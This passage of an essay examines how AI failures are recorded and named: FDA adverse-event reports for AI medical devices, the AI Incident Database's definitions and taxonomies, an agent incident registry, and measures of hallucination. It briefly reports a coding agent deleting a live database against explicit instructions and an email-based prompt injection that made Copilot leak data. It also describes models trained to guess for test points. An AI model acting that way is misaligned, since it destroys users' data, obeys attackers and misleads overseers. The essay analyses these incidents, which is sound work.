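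Manufacturers of many devices can still report malfunctions in quarterly summaries under a newer, voluntary programme. The summaries are public, and the rules exclude deaths and serious injuries from them. This makes the event type matter even more, because if a company wrongly labels an injury as a malfunction, a summary could also leave out details of the injury.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to replace MAUDE with it by the end of May. Morgan Lewis expects easier searching and faster publication, and notes that manufacturers' reporting duties stay the same (*Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). Faster publication should help outsiders spot patterns, but it won't correct reports filed under the wrong category.

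### What MAUDE records about AI-enabled devices

By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 of these devices to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of them. The researchers warn against concluding that these two products are bad, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

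Manufacturers had filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. They had filed only two as deaths, both of people using the glucose monitor, and neither report gave a reason to link the device to the death. Filing these as deaths is the opposite of the error Lalani and colleagues studied, although two cases are weak evidence of how common it is.

It would be useful to know what share of the 943 events came from the AI itself. Babic and colleagues give no figure, and the records are probably too poor to support one. Several kinds of problem are mixed together:

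- Reports about the microbe system mostly describe wrong identifications, many of which seem to come from gaps in its library of known microbes. Whether a gap in the library is a failure of the AI depends on where one draws the line.
- Many of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using an expired test strip.
- In one report on software that assesses blood flow in the heart, a patient got a false negative and later needed urgent treatment for chest pain. The manufacturer blamed a human analyst.

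Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for the heart case because the software was not at fault. This seems too strict, since user error can be a factor in a reportable event under the FDA's rules, and a regulator should hear about a patient who received a wrong result from an AI product and its analyst. The record should separate the harm from its cause, which a single event type cannot do.

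Missing information makes it harder still. None of the 943 reports gave the event's location, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to find out more. In one case, the manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the more detailed device codes. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices, and found neither for 826 of them (91%). Some of these 826 devices may be very safe, and others may be new or little used. Harm from software is also easy to miss. Britain's medicines and devices regulator has warned that such harm is mostly indirect and may not be obvious, according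 to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home after a false negative may never learn that the software was wrong.

Among the devices with records, the most common problem categories were software (38 devices), usage (31) and output (26). The software category covers ordinary programs as well as AI, so it cannot show how many of the 38 had a fault in the AI. Coding at this level is fairly consistent, at least among researchers. Two who independently sorted 179 safety notices reached a kappa of 0.80.

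Usage problems had one of the strongest links with recalls. Devices with these problems were recalled at about 3.3 times the rate of comparable devices without them, though the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71. The word "usage" suggests user error, but the design may have led to the mistake. Babic and colleagues imagine a diabetes tool that gives its answer as log odds, a scale that few people can convert into a probability. Doctors would often misread the answer even though the algorithm worked as designed. A manufacturer could file those errors under usage or under the separate category for the human-device interface, which would reflect worse on its product.

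### AI terms in the device vocabulary

The international vocabulary now has some terms for AI. IMDRF's 2026 guide explains how to use them with the case of a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease. An AI system that checks chest X-rays fails to flag the patient's pneumonia. Treatment starts late, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The manufacturer investigates and finds too few elderly patients with other illnesses in the training data. These are the main codes in the guide's answer:

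| What the code describes | Code in the guide |
|---|---|
| Problem with the device | False Negative Result |
| Part of the device | Computer Software |
| Consequences for the patient | Misdiagnosis/Misclassification; Delay to Diagnosis; Delay to Treatment/Therapy |
| Investigation findings | Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified |
| Investigation conclusion | Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process |

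A missed finding therefore has a reasonable name, though the same name applies to ordinary laboratory tests. AI terms appear only in the findings and the conclusion, which the manufacturer fills in after investigating its own product. Until then, the report can list results as pending. If the manufacturer never examines its training data, or decides that the doctor was at fault, the record may contain no AI term. The FDA would still know from the product's name that the device uses AI, but not that the AI had failed.

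The codes in the guide's answer also don't record that a software update made the device worse at finding pneumonia, which an investigator would want to know. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after the update, which was meant to improve detection of other conditions.

Reports filed in the United States can use these terms too. According to the FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, the agency has fully harmonised its codes with IMDRF's and accepts either set in electronic reports. It now sends manufacturers' requests for new codes to IMDRF instead of adding codes itself. Officials from the Irish regulator and the FDA co-chair the working group that decides on these requests. In the latest yearly round, the group received 380 requests and accepted 128 changes, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). None of the changes added a device problem term, according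 to IMDRF's release notes (2026), although the group did revise the general software term.

Coders can also choose "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available". To find failures that still need a name, a regulator could count how often coders choose this for AI devices and read those reports first. Ren's study suggests that the count would be low, because it left out any problem category that applied to five devices or fewer, and this one is missing from its results. Either the existing terms are adequate, or coders settle for a vague one such as a software problem. Reading a sample of the reports with vague codes would show which.

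### Drift and other failures without an event

New terms would do little to help with the gradual loss of performance often called drift. This can happen when an AI system is used on patients who differ from those it was trained on, or when the link between symptoms and disease changes. Babic and colleagues say the FDA's system has no way to report this, because a change in the patient population is not an adverse event.

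Suppose an X-ray tool misses 10 of 100 pneumonia cases one year and 20 of 100 the next. Each miss, if somebody noticed it, could produce a correct report of a false negative. But an FDA reviewer who saw 20 reports instead of 10 could not tell whether the tool had become worse or twice as many hospitals were using it, since MAUDE does not record how often people use a device. The proportional reporting ratio would not help either, because false negatives would probably make up most of the tool's reports in both years and their share would hardly change.

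When a device outputs a probability, even a single error is hard to identify. If it gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it may have worked correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong. Nobody could learn this from one patient's report, or learn that a device works well on average but badly for one ethnic group.

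Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results, and to assess performance in different groups. This could catch drift before anyone connects it with an injured patient. However, manufacturers would still be measuring their own products, and one that chose an easy test could report good results every quarter. Babic and colleagues want the FDA to recommend the benchmarks after consulting industry. That would help, especially if the agency could also rerun some of the tests on hospital data.

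## The AI Incident Database and the taxonomies applied to it

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It relies on published sources, mostly news articles, while MAUDE depends mainly on manufacturers' reports. A small team of editors sorts and labels the material. The database held more than 1,200 incidents by November 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025).

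The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its executive director, Sean McGregor, explained in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that the project chose the word "incident" for its entries because "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm. "Incident" can cover both a car crash and a scam that uses a cloned voice.

### From news article to incident

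Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), anyone can submit a source, such as an article or a court filing, which the database calls a *report*. An editor checks that the report describes a specific event that caused or nearly caused harm, and that an AI system contributed to that harm or near miss. An event fails the second check if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, a leak of employees' data from a company's AI project fails if the cause was an ordinary weakness in access controls.

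When the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the new report to the existing record. For example, a report of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a later report of a regulator's investigation belong to the same incident. For a new event, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then adds tags from a controlled vocabulary for the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the people or things harmed, and the systems involved. Titles use words like "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute, because the editors record allegations without ruling on them.

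The editors also keep the full text of each source, so anyone who doubts a label can check it against the original wording without asking a company for permission. Verbatim terms serve the same purpose in drug trials. The editors write the terms, assign them and hold the records, but they don't investigate. The quality of a record therefore depends on the work of the journalist, court or regulator that investigated the event.

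### Incidents, issues and variants

In the database, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Near harm means that only luck or outside help prevented the harm. It is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked.

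At first the editors had no category other than the incident, and by 2022 they had a backlog of reports that did not fit it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. None identified a person whom the system had mistaken for someone else. The editors could have counted the surveillance itself as a violation of privacy, but the guards would arguably have caused similar harm without the software. The editors introduced the *issue*, a harm that has yet to occur or be detected, so they could keep such reports without calling them incidents.

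The AI Incident Database uses *variants* to handle repeated events. A variant is a further event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, which editors can file under the first incident. Without variants, a checkpoint system that misidentified a thousand people could require a thousand separate records, which would overwhelm the editors and teach readers little. Editors may still create a separate record if grouping would hide something important, such as a different place or a different institution's response. The number of incidents therefore doesn't show how many harmful events occurred, still less how many people were harmed.

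Other collections define incidents differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are governments, runs a monitor that groups news stories automatically. Its definition of an *incident* requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm a *hazard*.

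The AIAAIC repository, whose name stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also covers software that isn't AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as a "sudden" public event that "causes or potentially causes harm". Long-running disputes about a system aren't sudden, which may be why the repository also collects controversies.

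| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident |
| Researchers describe a possible attack on a type of model, but nobody has used it | Issue | Probably a hazard | Probably not an incident |

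The AI Incident Database column follows Atherton and McGregor's own examples, and the other two apply the published definitions. The bank case makes totals hardest to compare, because it counts as an incident in two collections but not in the third. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected "hazard" to become the usual word and planned to align their "issues" with it. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue". Changing the word alone would not make the counts match, because the definitions would still put near harm in different categories. Laws add narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act.

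### What each taxonomy asks

McGregor (2021) argued in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AI Incident Database should carry several views because reasonable people will classify the same event differently. The database now has taxonomies from three sources, and its editors do not try to give every incident one correct classification.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a taxonomy for recording what harm occurred. It separates *tangible* harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from *intangible* harm, such as a violation of rights. Annotators also record whether the harm had a clear link to the technology, whether anyone built or used the system to do harm, and how much control people had over the system.

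Annotators use the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to record what an AI system was for, how it worked, and which technical fault led to the harm. News articles seldom reveal the fault, so the annotator marks each label "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. The annotator also links the label to a passage in the source and can explain the reasoning. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor applied the taxonomy to 41 incidents. They assigned an average of 1.2 goals and 3.8 technical causes per incident, and marked slightly more than half of all the labels "potential".

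The MIT AI Risk Repository contributed two schemes that its researchers first designed to classify risks, not past incidents. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain scheme sorts by subject, such as misinformation or discrimination, and currently has 24 subdomains.

People have applied these taxonomies to only part of the database. When it had a little over 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a faster method, in which a language model classified every report in the database under the MIT schemes. This work became MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which also scores severity from 1 to 5 on a scale based on CSET's work. The tracker covers far more cases, but it uses the same reports as the database,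 so agreement between their totals would not independently confirm either one.

### One arrest under every scheme

In Incident 72, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". This is an incident under all three definitions above, but the taxonomies describe it in quite different terms.

| Scheme | Question | Labels |
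|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm occurred, and to whom? | Violation of civil liberties; one identifiable victim; no intent to harm; tangible harm debatable |
| GMF | What was the system for, how did it work, and what went wrong? | Translation; neural network and distributional learning; distributional bias and limited training data |
| MIT causal | Who or what was responsible, was it intentional, and when did it arise? | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
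| MIT domain | What kind of risk was it? | Misinformation, discrimination or human-computer interaction |

The GMF labels are Pittaras and McGregor's. The others apply each scheme's published definitions, and a trained annotator might choose differently.

The schemes differ most in how they treat the police. Facebook's software made the translation, but officers decided to arrest someone because of it. The GMF labels leave out this decision because they cover only technical causes. In the MIT causal scheme, labelling the cause "AI" or "human" leaves out the part played by the other. CSET's scale of autonomy, as defined on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, comes closer to covering both, but the answer depends on which step the annotator rates. The translation appeared without human oversight, which is the highest level of autonomy. For the arrest, the software only gave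 information to people who chose to act on it, which is the lowest level.

Each scheme also groups the case with different incidents. A search by GMF goal returns it alongside Google Translate's pairing of "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". A search for violations of civil liberties should return it with wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. An engineer improving a translation system needs the first list and a civil rights lawyer needs the second, so having several taxonomies helps here. It would mislead only if someone took one scheme's total as the number of such failures.

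The technical labels may also become outdated. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, visual object detection is the most common known technology among incidents with GMF labels, with 74 incidents. Chatbots are the known goal in only 18. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on older methods could leave most new incidents under "other", while constant revision would make it hard to compare incidents across years.

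### What the editors learned from 750 incidents

Paeth and colleagues looked for the cases that the editors had found most difficult. Many were missing facts. Sometimes a company knows a fact, such as which version of a model was running, but has not published it. In other cases nobody can find out, perhaps because the system kept no adequate logs. Mandatory reporting would help with the first problem but not much with the second. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the AI, so some doubt about causes will remain under any reporting system.

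Deciding where an incident starts and ends was also difficult. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children were taken into foster care. An editor could reasonably record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

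Under the 2026 guide, editors date a long episode from the first documented harm, and they may keep one record for a whole campaign and another for an important event within it. Keeping both makes particular cases easier to find, but anyone who adds up the records will count some harm twice.

Some harms are visible only in aggregate. One incident concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors included it because of the possible damage to society, although no particular viewer was clearly harmed. Under the 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events is classed as an issue, so the same report might not become an incident today. A change in the rules can alter the trend in recorded incidents even if AI systems behave as before.

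There is little evidence on how often annotators agree. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and other people review their work. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. They report no percentage agreement or kappa, so readers cannot compare their results with the studies of medical coders. Such a figure should be fairly easy to calculate, since the database appears to store the two annotators' answers separately. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels don't measure agreement, because they record how sure one annotator was, and other annotators may disagree even with a confident choice.

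### Who edits and who pays

The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor, and three voting board members. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, while the next named person has contributed 93. Having one main contributor probably makes the records more consistent than having many would, but it also means that one person's reading habits affect which incidents are included.

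Some of the people who run the database also helped write its taxonomies. Heather Frase, a board member, worked on CSET's, and McGregor co-wrote GMF. This is much less worrying than a manufacturer classifying the results of its own trial, since neither has a product to protect, but it makes outside checks on the labels more valuable.

The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, gives the database substantial support, and several of the institute's engineers work on the software. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended a $100,000 grant. In January 2026, with hosting costs rising, McGregor (2026) proposed in *Funding the AIID* that the database rely more on companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. The trial group of sponsors, led by the company Trustible, would get early access to data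 and "direct input into the development of the database".

That offer deserves some caution. Unlike a drug manufacturer, which gains when a harm looks minor, a compliance company may gain when AI looks dangerous, because worried customers buy more help. It would then have a reason to push for more recorded incidents and more alarming labels. There is no evidence that this has happened, and it would be fairly easy to detect because the source texts are public. A published list of what each sponsor asked for would also help.

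The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) gives the rules for admitting a new taxonomy. Contributors need expertise and a documented method, preferably with peer review. The categories must be clear enough to settle disputes, free of political bias and not tied to selling a product. Preference goes to organisations that will maintain their taxonomy and apply it to new incidents. The contributors, not the database, remain responsible for the result.

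The rule that categories should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties" is sensible for a collection of unproven allegations. Read strictly, however, it might exclude a category such as "inadequate testing", even where a court had found that testing was inadequate. The policy does not bar AI developers from contributing a taxonomy, but theirs would have to meet the same tests as any other and would be added to the existing taxonomies, not replace them.

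### Public evidence and its gaps

The great advantage of these collections is that developers do not choose the labels, so an AI company cannot file a serious event under a milder term, as SmithKline Beecham's coders did with "emotional lability". Outsiders may also notice things that a company's own systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

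The database's editors can work only with what becomes public. Atherton and McGregor expect it to over-represent rich countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language news. Harm inside a private organisation, or harm that looks like ordinary administration, is easier to miss. They also warn against using the counts to compare how safe companies are, because the database, like MAUDE, has no record of how often people used each product. The database also lacks the legal duty to report that backs MAUDE.

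The database also depends on journalists' wording. If a reporter takes the description of a fault from the developer's press statement, the developer has in effect supplied the verbatim term. Research that uses these collections can depend even more on press coverage. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations respond to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They represented each entry by a single media article, which could easily omit a company's later correction or a regulator's findings.

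Turri and Dzombak (2022) wrote that leaving this work to private groups lets people with many different perspectives take part, but that a government might coordinate the response better. They also suggested letting developers' staff report anonymously, much as aviation workers in the United States can report confidentially. Anonymous reports could cover some of the private events that never reach a newspaper, though editors would find these reports harder to check.

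### Agents and the case for standard definitions

AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or changing files, have made the choice of definition more important. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and September 2026. In one, a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, though no customer is known to have been harmed. The registry labels the first harm *realised* and the second *demonstrated*.

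| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw found and responsibly disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry therefore contains either 487 agent incidents or 184, depending on whether demonstrations count. Under the AI Incident Database's definitions, most of the demonstrations would be issues rather than incidents. The 38% share with realised harm mostly reflects how many security researchers publish their findings, and Kumar and colleagues rightly do not treat it as a measure of risk. For 390 of the 487 records, public sources contained no information on whether safeguards had worked, which is often what a developer trying to prevent a repeat would most want to know.

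Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest. Their separation of demonstrated flaws from real harm goes against the company's interest because it lowers the count of harmful events. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the researchers rightly report no agreement figure. This leaves another set of AI labels without a measure of reliability.

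It is still an open question whether everyone should adopt the same definitions. Sidhu and colleagues think different definitions cause friction, because a definition can decide who has to report what, but they see several taxonomies as useful because people can use each to answer a different question. The OECD has proposed a common reporting framework that countries can adapt to their own laws. The AI Incident Database instead uses what its page *Defining an “AI Incident”* describes as "adaptive criteria", which grow as editors meet new cases. Its reason is that people still disagree about what counts as AI, whereas aviation has clear definitions.

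There is a good case for a flexible definition of "incident" while the technology is changing this fast. If the editors had fixed theirs in 2020, they would have had no place for the checkpoint reports. Collections could still avoid much of the disagreement, without sharing a single definition, by recording in a separate field whether harm occurred, nearly occurred or was only possible. Anyone could then count whichever events they wanted. Kumar and colleagues' label for realised harm already does part of this. Such a field would not be enough for a law, because developers need to know in advance which events they must report.

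## Hallucination, sycophancy and other names for AI failures

When a chatbot cites a court case that never happened, most people call it a *hallucination*. Unlike a new term in MedDRA, the word didn't need anyone's approval. Researchers, AI companies and newspapers each picked it up and used it a little differently. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched 14 databases for definitions of the word as applied to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They found 333 documents that gave or borrowed a definition, but no agreement among them.

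### From sharper images to false statements

One of the earliest uses of "hallucination" in AI was positive. In 2000, computer vision researchers wrote software that guessed the missing detail in a low-resolution image and added the pixels, and called this hallucination. Others later used the word for a fault in which software reported objects that were not in a picture.

In 2017 the translation researchers Koehn and Knowles described translations that were fluent but unrelated to the original sentence. Another team then showed how to provoke such failures by making a small change to the input, such as a misspelling, and checking whether the translation became much worse. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) uses "hallucination" in this narrow sense and notes that such failures are rare when the input is clean.

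The meaning then widened, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. For researchers working on summaries, a hallucination was anything in the summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once chatbots were answering questions without a source document, the term came to mean a fluent but false statement. Some researchers now also use it for an AI agent's actions when they don't fit its instructions or surroundings, which overlaps with what Anthropic calls "unintended actions".

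The same output can be an error under one of these meanings and not under another. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries for search results, presented an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, according to *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025). Someone who checked the summary only against the article might find no error, even though the claim is false.

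Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should state what they take as true, what information the model had access to, and which source takes priority if two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one checkable claim in it is false by that standard. In their example, a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the passage takes priority, but correct if the real world does.

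The proposal would make published figures much easier to compare. But it treats a long report with one wrong date the same as a wholly invented one, so an overseer would also need to measure how much of a report was false and how much the errors mattered.

### Who coined and spread the word

The history of "hallucination" doesn't support some critics' suspicion that AI companies invented the term to make false statements sound like a quirk. The image researchers who used the term in 2000 were at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the team that provoked translation failures in 2018 worked at Google, but they were describing a fault to other specialists, years before Google had a chatbot to defend. A drug manufacturer paid for the meeting that defined "discontinuation syndrome", but nothing similar seems to have happened with "hallucination".

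Companies probably helped to popularise the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. "Hallucinate" was a word of the year for 2023. The press articles in their study were mainly interviews with the heads of big technology companies, who talked about preventing the problem in future.

"Hallucination" is also probably not a soft word, since "error" would have been milder. *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025), a blog post by an economist who had studied invented citations, describes how people often used hallucinations as a "gotcha" against AI optimists.

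### Objections from psychiatry and ethics

Maleki and colleagues summarise two objections to the term "hallucination" that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and a colleague raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that the term is inaccurate, because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model has no senses. Its errors come from its training data and from what users type. The second is that the word links a product fault with a symptom of schizophrenia, which could add to the stigma that patients already face.

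The first objection is correct but may not matter much. Few people who hear that a chatbot hallucinated a citation think it saw one. The stigma would matter more if it occurred, but Maleki and colleagues cite no measurement of it.

A more important objection for oversight is that the word "hallucination" makes a design choice look like a mishap. *AI isn't hallucinating, we are*, a newsletter article, describes how commentators blamed a journalist for pushing a Microsoft chatbot until it behaved strangely, without discussing the people who had built it. It draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that if everyone accepts bugs as normal, nobody can hold the designers responsible for them. Car and aircraft makers don't get that allowance. Whether the objection holds for hallucinations depends on how much control developers have over them, and some of the best evidence of that comes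 from developers.

### Developers' explanation of why models guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their co-author Adam Kalai, it gave three different wrong dates.

Hallucination comes partly from how a model first learns, which is by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a large model rarely gets it wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model trained well in this way will still make some false statements, at a rate close to the share of such arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get roughly a fifth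 of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Developers then train the model further and test it, and most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, so over thousands of questions it scores higher than a model that declines to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to students guessing in a hard exam and write that hallucinations "need not be mysterious".

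OpenAI also says that hallucinations are not inevitable. This is consistent with the earlier paper, despite its title, because that paper's result is about a model that always produces a statement. Later training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure.

By OpenAI's own account, models guess partly because developers reward them for it. The company mostly blames the tests, many of which other people wrote, and asks for tests that penalise confident errors. That is sensible, but a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training however public tests score them. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, was a little more direct, writing that grading which doesn't penalise wrong answers gives an incentive to guess to models "and the labs training them".

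### How the formula sets the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert should know. The model cannot search the web and is told that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

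Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, so a model that knows a great deal can have a terrible rate. Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong | 8 | 20 |
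| Declined | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 8% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 8% | 33% |

Model C looks more than twice as bad on the first measure, and model D more than twice as bad on the second. Someone who asks ordinary questions and doesn't check the answers would be safer with C. But someone asking about an obscure topic that neither model can answer questions on would be safer with D, which often responds "I don't know."

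OpenAI uses the second measure. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. OpenAI calls the 75% and 26% figures hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis's formula would give rates of 99% and 33% for the same answers. Both methods show a large improvement that accuracy alone would have hidden, since the older model's accuracy was two percentage points higher.

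In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so rates from its current test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, cannot be compared with earlier ones. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The shares of wrong answers, and Claude's share of right answers, are calculated from the published rates and a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

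| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | 4–5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

A newspaper could accurately report that Claude Opus 5.5 hallucinates 50% of the time or that it gives a false answer to 17% of very hard questions. Neither figure measures how often the model misleads people in ordinary use, where the questions are mostly easier and the model can often look things up.

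The trend is hard to read in the figures for OpenAI's models. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the old test, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its rate on the new test was 50%. Artificial Analysis later reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rise from 50% to 59% does not necessarily mean more false answers. For example, if a model's right answers went from 60 to 70 in 100 between versions, its wrong answers would fall from 20 to about 18 even with that rise in the rate.

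The choice of grader could also affect the rate. In the 2025 test, Artificial Analysis used a Google model because it agreed best with human graders. Google's models now have the lowest rates, but short, exact answers leave little room for favouritism, and the grader's own model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was among those with high hallucination rates.

The spread from 4% to 59% matters to the argument about mishaps, because all of these models came out within a few months of one another and a fault that no developer could help would hardly vary so much. Reducing it may also mean fewer right answers, since Gemini 4 Argon gave fewer than the other two models in the table. How a developer weighs wrong answers against missing ones is a design choice, which the word "hallucination" tends to hide.

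### Confabulation, bullshit and false output

People who dislike "hallucination" have proposed many replacements. These are the main ones:

| Term | What it suggests about the cause | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system perceived something that was not there | Nobody in particular |
| Confabulation | The system filled a gap in its memory without meaning to deceive | Nobody in particular, though the gap is a clue |
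| Bullshit | The system produces text without regard for truth | Whoever built it that way or relied on it |
| False output | Nothing | Left open for an investigator |

NIST, the US standards body, chose "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on generative AI and defined it as confidently stated but false content. In medicine, patients with damaged memories confabulate when they fill the gaps with events that never happened and believe them. The term fits a model that invents a birthday better than "hallucination" does, because the error is about facts rather than perception. NIST noted the complaint that "hallucination" makes software seem human, but "confabulation", also a medical term, has the same problem.

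The philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense, to "hallucination". A bullshitter in this sense doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who knows it and hides it. According to PsyPost's summary of the argument, "hallucination" suggests that the system tried to perceive the world and failed, when it is designed only to produce humanlike text. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* adds the practical concern that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its programmers and users.

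"Bullshit" directs attention to the design, but it describes a human vice, so it is an odd choice for anyone trying to avoid humanlike language. It also fits current models less well than those of a few years ago. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, declines nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, so it is responding to something connected with the truth, because its developer trained it to. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) criticises all three metaphors.

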